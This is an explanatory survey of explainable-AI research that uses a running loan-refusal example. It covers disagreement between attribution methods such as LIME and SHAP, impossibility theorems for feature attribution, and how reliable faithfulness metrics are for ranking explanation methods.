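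Explanations can also make people rely on a system too readily. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers came with supporting explanations, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The explanations were reasons to believe the answer, not accounts of how the model had produced it, so the experiment tested whether such reasons help people decide and did not test whether they were faithful to the model.

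The earlier test with loan officers, which counts the wrong refusals they catch, therefore needs a second count. Officers who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score, so the bank would also have to count the sound refusals they overturned.

### Measured and felt understanding

People's own reports of whether they understand can be misleading, though they are easier to collect than test results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to choose the best age to start claiming a state pension in the United States. They received no explanations, explanations they could act on, or "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information. People given explanations they could act on did better on objective tests of what they had learned, but they were no more satisfied than people given placebic ones, so a satisfaction survey alone would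 not have distinguished the two kinds.

Hase and Bansal had similarly found in 2020 that participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. Sovrano and Vitali cite another study from that year, in which Buçinca and colleagues warned that people do not necessarily perform better with systems they prefer and trust more. Ratings are poor evidence of what readers have learned, but they can still show whether people are willing to read an explanation, which matters to a bank that wants applicants to use its letters.

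Specialists can misjudge their own understanding too. *Position*, a paper that Moshkovitz and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, cites earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. The paper also reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Of these, 76 per cent said the method had helped moderately or significantly. The same people reported many problems:

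| Problem | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users | 44.1% | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% | 13 |
| Found it unclear how to choose the method's settings | 26.5% | 9 |
| Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% | 8 |

Only 35.3 per cent had used a quantitative metric to check whether their explanations were correct, and 11.8 per cent (four people) had run a user study. Another 14.7 per cent had not checked and instead judged by plausibility, assuming the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. People most often chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent), and less often because it was backed by rigorous research (29.4 per cent).

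The sample is small, so each person accounts for about three percentage points. About 70 per cent of respondents worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. As *Position* acknowledges, people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, which would make the share who reported a benefit too high.

### Which claims need people?

*Position* traces these problems to the habit of producing methods before defining what they are for, which Haufe and colleagues criticised. Of the 617 conference papers in its literature survey, 77 per cent proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11 per cent formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. A language model classified the papers, and the team agreed with 88 per cent of the 25 classifications it checked by hand.

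*Position* mainly argues that a paper on a new method should specify what the method explains (the explanandum) and to whom. The audience matters because developers, auditors and applicants need different things. The paper also calls for claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the stated aim, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting.

One reason not to require a study with people in every paper is that such studies can need many participants. Suppose an explanans raises the share of correct predictions from 70 to 75 per cent. If each participant makes one prediction, a study needs about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Having each person make several predictions reduces that number, but a small study can easily miss a useful improvement.

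A more basic reason is that many claims in XAI are about models rather than people. For example, a program or a proof can check the claim "This is the smallest change in income that would reverse the refusal", and asking applicants would not help to verify it. *Position* accepts that mathematical guarantees have a place, and mainly criticizes methods presented as useful to someone. It exempts research that studies model internals for scientific understanding.

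It also argues against continuing to invent XAI methods and letting the theory follow, as happened with deep learning. Its reason is that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, whereas XAI has no comparable measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion. This argument is strongest for methods meant to give practical help, because a method meant only to find the smallest change already has a measure of success.

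For claims about usefulness, *Position* adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that researchers should validate an automatic metric in experiments with people before relying on it, and asks them to do so separately for each task. For example, a bank could test whether loan officers catch more unsound refusals when explanations are shorter. If they do, the bank could use length to compare new explanations for that task without recruiting officers each time. It would need another experiment before using length to judge letters to applicants, who know different things and want to use the explanation for something else.

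## When two methods explain the same decision differently, is one of them wrong?

A bank that runs both LIME and SHAP on the same refusal may get two different lists of reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

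The interviewees did not mind if the raw numbers differed, and 24 of them thought that values from different methods are not directly comparable. They said two explanantia disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19) or ranked the top features differently (18). Sixteen also cared whether the methods ranked particular features, such as salary and credit score, in the same order. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanans and against it in another.

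### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the k features with the largest attributions, and the other two compare the order of any features the user selects. Suppose method A ranks an applicant's features as income, debt, age and job tenure, while method B ranks them as debt, income, job tenure and age. Under both methods, income and debt counted towards refusal.

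| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top three | Features on both lists (income and debt) | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement, top three | Features on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement, top three | Features on both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement, top three | Features on both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all four | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
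| Pairwise rank agreement, all four | Pairs of features in the same order (4 of 6) | 0.67 |

Rank agreement is strict. If one method puts a new feature at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other feature moves down a place and the score is 0. Feature agreement can be too lenient, because any two lists of five features out of seven have at least three in common. Two such lists chosen at random would score 0.71 on average, so a score of 0.7 would not indicate agreement.

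### What the experiments found

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used news texts, photographs, and records of 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features each) and 1,000 German loan applicants (with 20 features each). The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the news texts, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used whole regions of the image as features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

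In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanantia for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one method or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient × input 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said that one explanans fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

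Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. This figure is based on the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested using a metric such as faithfulness. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna and colleagues (2024) claim only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

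Follow-up studies have changed parts of this design, and they show that explanantia can disagree even when only one method is used. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and found disagreement between runs, even with improved ways of estimating the values. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare different types of model that made the same predictions, and found that their attributions differed. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studied how the choice of perturbation changes the attributions for models that detect floods in radar images.

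### Four causes and how to test for them

Krishna and colleagues left the causes of disagreement to future work. There are at least four, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | What happens to the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different explananda | Write down the quantity that each method computes, and convert one into the other if possible | It vanishes, because the methods answered different questions |
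| Different baselines or neighbourhoods | Rerun both methods with the same settings | It vanishes if the settings caused it |
| Sampling noise | Rerun each method with new random draws, then with more samples | It shrinks |
| Error | Compare the result with an exact calculation, or test its claim by changing the input | It remains until somebody corrects the error |

Some of the methods that disagreed in Krishna and colleagues' results probably have different explananda. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. A linear model shows why. Suppose an applicant's refusal score is 0.01 for each percentage point of income that goes to debt payments, plus 0.1 for each missed payment. For an applicant who spends 55 per cent of income on debt payments and has missed one payment,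 the gradient is 0.01 for debt and 0.1 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Gradient × input gives 0.55 and 0.10, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, so debt ranks first. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of a feature, while the other two measure how much each feature contributes to the score, so multiplying the gradient by the inputs removes the disagreement.

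*GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and how they treat interactions between features. For example, the interventional and conditional rules fill in missing features differently, so they gave the two identical missed-payment records different Shapley values. The model is also part of the explanandum, so explanations of two different models have different explananda even if the models' predictions match. Users also bring several explananda to the same tool. Of the 34 people surveyed for *Position*, 58.8 per cent wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9 per cent wanted to debug a model, so at least four people wanted both.

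The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. The earlier applicant's debt raised her score by 0.20 compared with the average applicant and by 0.30 compared with approved applicants. If her short job tenure added 0.25 in both comparisons, tenure would outrank debt in the first but not in the second. The choice of neighbourhood can have a similar effect. If a model refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 40 per cent, LIME will assign debt no influence for an applicant at 55 per cent when it samples only ratios within 10 points of hers. It will assign debt some influence when it samples ratios within 20 points, because some of those are below 40 per cent. These disagreements disappear once the explanandum specifies the comparison and the range of changes.

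Noise matters most when two features have similar values. Suppose the true values are 0.40 for debt and 0.38 for income, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Income will rank first in about 39 per cent of runs. With 100 times as many samples, that share falls to about 0.2 per cent. Noise probably explains little of the disagreement in Krishna and colleagues' study, because they increased the sample sizes until the results barely changed and computed the Shapley values for COMPAS exactly.

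Researchers can find real errors in an explanans only by comparing it with something other than another explanans. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP values of features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside a model with the measured causal effects of those features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features involved when the researchers inserted sentiment into a text, but only 0.52 and 0.51 when they deleted it. The model's activity did reflect the deletion correctly in 77 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that a deletion changes many features slightly, so a value near zero is not evidence that a feature had no effect.

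### Can an explanation method be wrong?

Freiesleben and König consider it a misconception in the field that XAI methods can be wrong. In their view, methods "describe the formal aspects they describe", and the mistake is to read more into the result. In the model with a threshold at 40 per cent, the gradient for an applicant at 55 per cent is zero. This is correct, because a small change in her debt would not affect the decision. The mistake would be to conclude that her debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

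Freiesleben and König apply the same reasoning to attacks such as the one by Slack and colleagues, whose specially built classifiers fooled LIME and SHAP. A simple explanans of a complex model must leave something out, and an attacker can hide bad behaviour in what it omits. Freiesleben and König recommend using several methods that describe different aspects of a model, since it is harder to fool them all. They also accept that the attacks show how difficult the results are to interpret, and they want papers to explain what high, negative and near-zero values mean.

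This position is right about methods that compute a well-defined quantity exactly. An approximation, however, can get its quantity wrong, as SHAP does when it uses too few samples. Other methods have no definition apart from their own algorithm, which was Haufe and colleagues' complaint about LIME. Such a method cannot be wrong, but only because there is no independent definition to check its output against. Once its inventors recommend it for a purpose, such as telling applicants what to change, it can fail at that purpose.

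Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which explanans is correct usually "ill-posed", because in their view it amounts to asking which mathematical conditions one prefers. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, look for assumptions at a deeper level. They examined the papers that introduced well-known methods and asked whether each treats explanations as existing independently of people, and how it thinks people can know them. They sorted the methods into four "paradigms":

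| Paradigm | Assumption about explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and the model reveals them completely | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Contemporary realist | They exist, but people see them only from a particular standpoint | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP |
| Interpretive | They exist in the human mind and should fit human understanding | LRP |
| Postmodern | They exist only in relation to something else | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |

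Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing methods across paradigms may be difficult or even meaningless. For example, DeepLIFT explains an output by its difference from a reference output, and they warn that scientific research should not use it as if it gave an absolute explanation.

The analysis usefully shows that the inventors of similar-looking methods justified them in very different ways. But an explanation that depends on a reference point is no less real. "Her debt raised her score by 0.20 compared with the average applicant" is relative, but anyone with the model can check it. SHAP also explains a difference from a baseline, yet Mattioli and colleagues class it as realist because its baseline comes from the training data. They do not assess whether the methods are correct, and they accept that later researchers may justify a method differently than its inventors did. We therefore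 cannot use the labels to decide which of two explanantia to believe, but we can often compare the two if the explanandum of each is stated.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Many people want to know what would happen if one feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at answering this. Their theorem covers every method that meets two conditions, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do:

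- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

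A model with one feature shows why the attribution can be uninformative. The baseline is a debt ratio of 35 per cent and the applicant's ratio is 55 per cent.

| Debt ratio | Refusal score, model A | Refusal score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (baseline) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 55% (applicant) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Every complete method must give debt an attribution of 0.20 in both models, because that is the whole difference from the baseline. But nobody can tell from this attribution how lowering her ratio to 50 per cent would change the applicant's score, which would fall under model A and rise under model B.

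The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as a score that rises with debt and one that falls. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising one behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the probability of recognising the other, each for the worst-case model. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

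Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the two conditions, and the theorem shows that meeting them does not make a method useful for this question. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

A worst-case guarantee does not show how often the problem arises. If the bank knows that its score never falls as debt rises, it can rule out model B, and the attribution becomes informative again. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attribution methods on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They measured how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close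 to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

The theorem does not cover every situation. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, the user can skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect a feature's influence with probability

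1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the range of changes and L is the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. If ε is 5 per cent of Lδ, 22 queries give a probability of 90 per cent. The number grows exponentially when several features can change together, and one example with ten pixels needed about 20,000 queries.

These results support Freiesleben and König's view more than they contradict it. The value of 0.20 is correct as a share of the difference from the baseline, and it misleads only when read as advice. But this misreading is common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

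According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Han and colleagues proved that every perturbation-based attribution fails to match the model in some neighbourhood. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features, where equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders. It proves that no ranking can be faithful to each of these models, stay the same for all of them and still put every pair of features in order. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The result is a problem for someone who wants one ranking for a whole family of models. The bank's applicant wants an explanation of the model that refused her, so a different ranking for another model does not contradict hers.

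### Is agreement between methods evidence?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria for trusting an explanation when nobody knows the correct one. The first to check is explanation method robustness. A single method should give similar explanantia for similar cases and different ones for clearly different cases. The other is explanatory robustness, which requires different methods with the same goal to agree on the same case. In simplified form,

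d(e_A(z), e_B(z)) < ε

where z is an input with its output, e_A and e_B are the two explanantia in comparable form, d is a measure of distance and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The methods should also give different explanantia when the cases are clearly different, because methods that agree about everything may agree for the wrong reasons. A pair of methods that both return "debt" for every applicant would fail this part. So would heatmaps that look the same for trained and random networks.

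Schuster and Boge treat the criteria as necessary but not sufficient. They acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing the criteria is a bad sign, and that researchers still have to test how often explanantia that pass are correct. Their condition that methods share a goal needs to be stricter than "explaining an individual decision". LIME and SHAP share that goal, but LIME can measure a feature's local influence and SHAP its share of the prediction. Schuster and Boge count disagreement between the two as a failure of robustness, although both may be right.

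Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each method correctly names the most important of five features 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four. If the mistakes are independent, the methods agree on the right feature 36 per cent of the time and on the same wrong one 4 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, an answer they agree on is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as with one method alone.

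Popular methods are often far from independent, so their agreement can be weak evidence that they are right. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs for altered inputs, and the same attack fooled both. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so it is not independent of the gradient either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats strong disagreement as a warning, but adds that "high agreement can still be jointly wrong".

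Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This might make the model simpler, which would justify the agreement, but agreement produced by training is no longer an independent check. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* instead merges conflicting attributions and gives more weight to the more robust ones. Merging can reduce noise if the methods estimate the same quantity, but if one measures the effect of increasing a feature by one unit and the other measures the feature's share of the score, their average measures neither.

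Some researchers prefer to investigate disagreements, and *XALIGN* (2026) reports the view that they are a source of insight into the model. For the applicant at 55 per cent, the gradient is zero, but replacing her ratio with 35 per cent reverses the refusal. She can learn from the two results together that paying off a little debt will not help but paying off a lot will.

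## Do the scores rank explanation methods reliably?

A bank whose explanation methods disagree about a refusal could score each method and keep the one that scores best. That would help only if the scores were reliable. A reliable bathroom scale shows the same weight when someone steps on it twice, roughly agrees with other scales, and ranks two people in the same order whether it is set to kilograms or pounds. Researchers have tested explanation metrics in similar ways, and many of the metrics did badly.

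### Do repeated measurements agree?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic attempt to test whether the scores rank explanation methods reliably. Its tests come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and personality traits. One test checks whether the ranking of explanation methods is consistent across images. Another checks whether different metrics of faithfulness agree. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. Schiller and colleagues cite it as evidence that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable, and advise against using faithfulness as the only criterion.

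A metric can rank methods reliably on average but be of little use for a single case. Suppose it scores method A above method B on 55 per cent of inputs. In about 99.9 per cent of tests with 1,000 inputs, A will score higher on most inputs, so the study will look conclusive and other researchers will be able to replicate it. But B will still score higher for almost half of applicants. A bank could use such a result to choose a method for all its letters, but not to assume that A's explanans is the better one for a particular applicant.

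Schiller and colleagues checked the reliability of eight metrics for explanations of a model's uncertainty, using data on wine quality and images of handwritten digits. Most metrics ranked the explanation methods consistently from one sample to another, but agreement between methods was low. They conclude that no single metric is enough.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned such tests into a general procedure called MetaQuantus, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. It checks two things about a metric:

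1. Resilience to noise. After a change too small to matter, the scores should stay about the same.
2. Reactivity to randomness. After a change that destroys what the metric is supposed to measure, the scores should change.

Neither check is enough on its own. A metric that gives every explanans 0.5 is perfectly resilient but never reacts, while one that returns a random number fails the first check. Even a metric that passes both can be wrong, just as a scale that always reads two kilograms too high gives steady readings and still responds to added weight. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about this whole line of research, that knowing how reliably a metric measures something does not establish that it is the right thing to measure.

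The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods across different network designs and types of input, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues found a high risk that conflicting metrics would produce unreliable rankings, and they proposed a more robust way of evaluating methods. Expected Gradients ranked first, but comparable earlier studies had not included it. A ranking shows only which of the tested methods scored best.

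### Three methods on 32 datasets

Pereira and colleagues' comparison of LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on tabular data shows how much the best-scoring method depends on the metric. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. Pereira and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of 32 datasets and scored the explanantia with five metrics. The table gives the average results on four of them for one large group: models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses) of 70 to 75 per cent, on inputs that all three kinds of model classified correctly.

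| Metric | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | High | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

The first two metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate compares the attributions with the changes in output when features are perturbed, and Feature Ablation scores best by a wide margin. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, like the deletion metric, and gives all three methods similar scores. The other two metrics measure how much the explanans changes when the input changes slightly. Feature Ablation is the most stable on average, but LIME has the smallest worst-case changes.

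Pereira and colleagues suggest that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the two work similarly. If both replaced one feature at a time with the same baseline, the attributions would be exactly the changes that the metric measures, and the score would be a perfect 1 for any model. The result is therefore weak evidence that Feature Ablation is better than the other methods. Selectivity is a somewhat fairer test because it removes features cumulatively, and Feature Ablation's advantage almost disappears on that metric.

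Kernel SHAP's poor stability may also be partly due to the settings. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 altered copies of each input, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. Without further assumptions, 200 outputs are too few to determine 1,776 separate attributions. If Kernel SHAP draws new copies for each slightly changed input, its attributions will vary even if the model treats the two inputs identically, and that variation will count as instability under a sensitivity metric.

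The measurements themselves may also not be quite repeatable. For the most accurate models, on inputs that every model got wrong, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.438 and its maximum sensitivity was 0.360. A maximum cannot be smaller than the average of the same values, so the two figures must come from different random draws or from calculations that differ in some other way.

The order of the methods also changed between groups. In that same group, LIME had a better Faithfulness Estimate than Kernel SHAP (0.50 against 0.21), the reverse of their order in the table.

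### What a faithfulness metric consists of

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the conflict between faithfulness metrics has nothing to do with faulty measurement. In their view, "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and each metric completes it differently. They describe a metric by three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original one
- how to assess the model's response to each comparison
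- how to combine the assessments into one score

They write this as a formula that they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω)

Here e is the explanans, ν is the rule for drawing comparisons, and ω is one comparison, which determines an altered input x′. The rule ℓ assigns a value to the model's scores for x and x′, with higher values better for the explanans. 𝒜 combines these values, usually by taking their mean.

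They add conditions that keep the three parts separate. For example, the evaluator may not query the model to decide which comparisons to make, and a better assessment of one comparison may never lower a combined score built from single numbers. Under these conditions, they rebuild eight existing metrics so that each rebuilt version ranks explanantia exactly as the original does. The table shows six of them.

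| Metric | Altered inputs | Assessment | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | Minus the squared gap between the predicted and the actual drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input without a random set of features | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in the score | Mean (of one value) |
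| Area over the perturbation curve | The input with more and more of the top features perturbed | Drop in the score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The selected features only | Minus the drop in the score | Mean (of one value) |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The input with everything but the top features perturbed | Minus the absolute change in the score | Mean |

The first two metrics test whether the attributions match the changes in the model's score. The next two test whether the score depends on the features in the explanans, and the last two test whether those features are enough to maintain it. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve measure the model's response in the same way and differ only in which inputs they compare.

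Metrics that intervene on the model itself, such as ROAR, do not fit the formula, because it assumes one fixed model.

### Three metrics, three winners

To prove that the choice matters, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four features in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanans. With their numbers, suppose an application has four problems: high debt, missed payments, low income and short job tenure. Together they produce a refusal score of 20 points. Fixing only the debt lowers the score by 12 points, fixing only the missed payments by 3, only the income by 2 and only the tenure by 1. With just two problems, the score is as follows:

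| Remaining problems | Score |
|---|---|
| Debt and missed payments | 1 |
| Debt and tenure | 5 |
| Income and tenure | 6 |
| Missed payments and income | 7 |

There are three explanantia to compare. Their attributions are listed in the order debt, missed payments, income and tenure. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated using the top two features of each explanans.

| Explanans | Attributions | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
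|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A has the lowest infidelity because infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time, and A's attributions are exactly the four separate drops in the score. B has the best sufficiency because its top two features, missed payments and income, keep the score at 7 by themselves, which is higher than the score with only the top two features of A or C. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two features, income and tenure, leaves only debt and missed payments, which produce a score of 1.

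The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a problem never lowers the score. All three metrics are computed exactly, so more samples or better software would not reduce the differences between them.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why two metrics conflict. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share the idea but fill in its details differently, or they may agree on what to measure but measure it imperfectly. We should expect good metrics to converge only in the third case, which is the case reliability tests are designed for. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics mostly illustrate the second case. Each metric tests whether a claim about the model's behaviour is accurate, but an explanans does not specify which claim it makes.

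This explains the four-feature example well. But the formula only covers metrics based on the model's scores for an input and its altered versions, so their agreement about what faithfulness means is partly built in. It excludes the rival idea that an explanans is faithful only if it describes the computation inside the network. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of selected features.

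Their account also changes how to interpret low agreement between metrics. The disagreement may come from noise, which Tomsett and colleagues' tests can reveal, or from the metrics measuring different things. An evaluator can distinguish the two by repeating each metric with new random draws. If a metric's results hardly change, noise does not explain why it disagrees with the others.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

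When metrics conflict, Shanklin and colleagues recommend asking which one fits how people will use the explanans. They say the answer can depend on what the explanans is supposed to explain, what rules require it to disclose, and what purposes the disclosure serves.

One worked example is the letter that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in these letters, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. The letter names the factors with the largest shares.

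Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing reasons this way gives the same result as maximising a particular version of faithfulness correlation. If a bank evaluated the procedure with that version, no other letter of the same length could score higher. The test would be objective in the sense that anyone could repeat it, but its result would be certain in advance. The bank would still have to justify using this metric to identify the "principal reasons" that the law requires.

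Part of the justification concerns the reference profile. The researchers at Wells Fargo illustrated their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature, but also discussed others, including the point on the approval threshold closest to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find that all three kinds of reasons favour a reference near the threshold. The letter has to explain why the bank refused the applicant when it could have approved her. One example in the official interpretation of the law compares her with people at or slightly above the passing score. Finally, one purpose of the letters is to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the threshold does this less well.

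They could not decide how to treat factors that work together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

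Ranking factors by what happens when only one changes would solve this case, but it would give neither factor any credit when either one alone is enough for a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, and say a bank would have to explain why dividing up a joint effect should decide which reasons come first and how the resulting letter helps applicants find errors. They also leave it to future work to justify the other two parts, the assessment and the way of combining assessments. So their framework narrows the choice of metric but doesn't always produce one.

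### How settings can produce a winner

Even after choosing a metric, an evaluator has to set it up. The four-feature example shows what difference this can make. Comprehensiveness favoured C when the evaluator removed the top two features, but the order changes if she removes only one:

| Explanans | Top feature removed | Top two features removed | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 13 |
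| B | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 19 | 10.5 |

An evaluator can make A win by reporting only the first column, or C by reporting only the second, and either way would be using a published metric correctly. A reader who saw only one column would have no reason to suspect that the other gives a different winner.

Wickstrøm and colleagues found the same problem in real evaluations. An evaluator who can choose among three baselines, five list lengths and two ways of rescaling the attributions has 30 versions of one metric, and she needs only one that favours her method. Seth and Sankarapu list adjusting the settings to get a desired outcome as one of the main ways to manipulate an evaluation, and observe that researchers have put little effort into choosing them carefully.

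Even an honest evaluator can bias the comparison. Suppose someone invents a method, gets a disappointing score, notices that the baseline was a poor choice and changes it. The change is reasonable, but she probably would not have looked for a fault in the baseline if her method had won. The simplest protection is to commit to the settings before calculating any scores. Ranking methods over many settings, as Wickstrøm and colleagues propose, also helps. The last column of the table does this, and A wins. However, a method that wins on average may still be the wrong choice for letters that always contain two reasons.

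### The same problem with combined scores

Researchers sometimes combine several metrics into one score to produce a single ranking. Schiller and colleagues' framework, for example, gives each method an overall score. The choice of how to combine the metrics can also affect which method ranks first.

Suppose method A scores 0.9 for fidelity to the model and 0.3 for parsimony, while method B scores 0.6 for both. The ordinary average is 0.6 for each, so they tie. The harmonic mean, which penalises a low score more heavily, is

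2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45

for A and 0.6 for B, so B wins. If the evaluator goes back to the ordinary average and gives fidelity slightly more than half of the weight, A wins.

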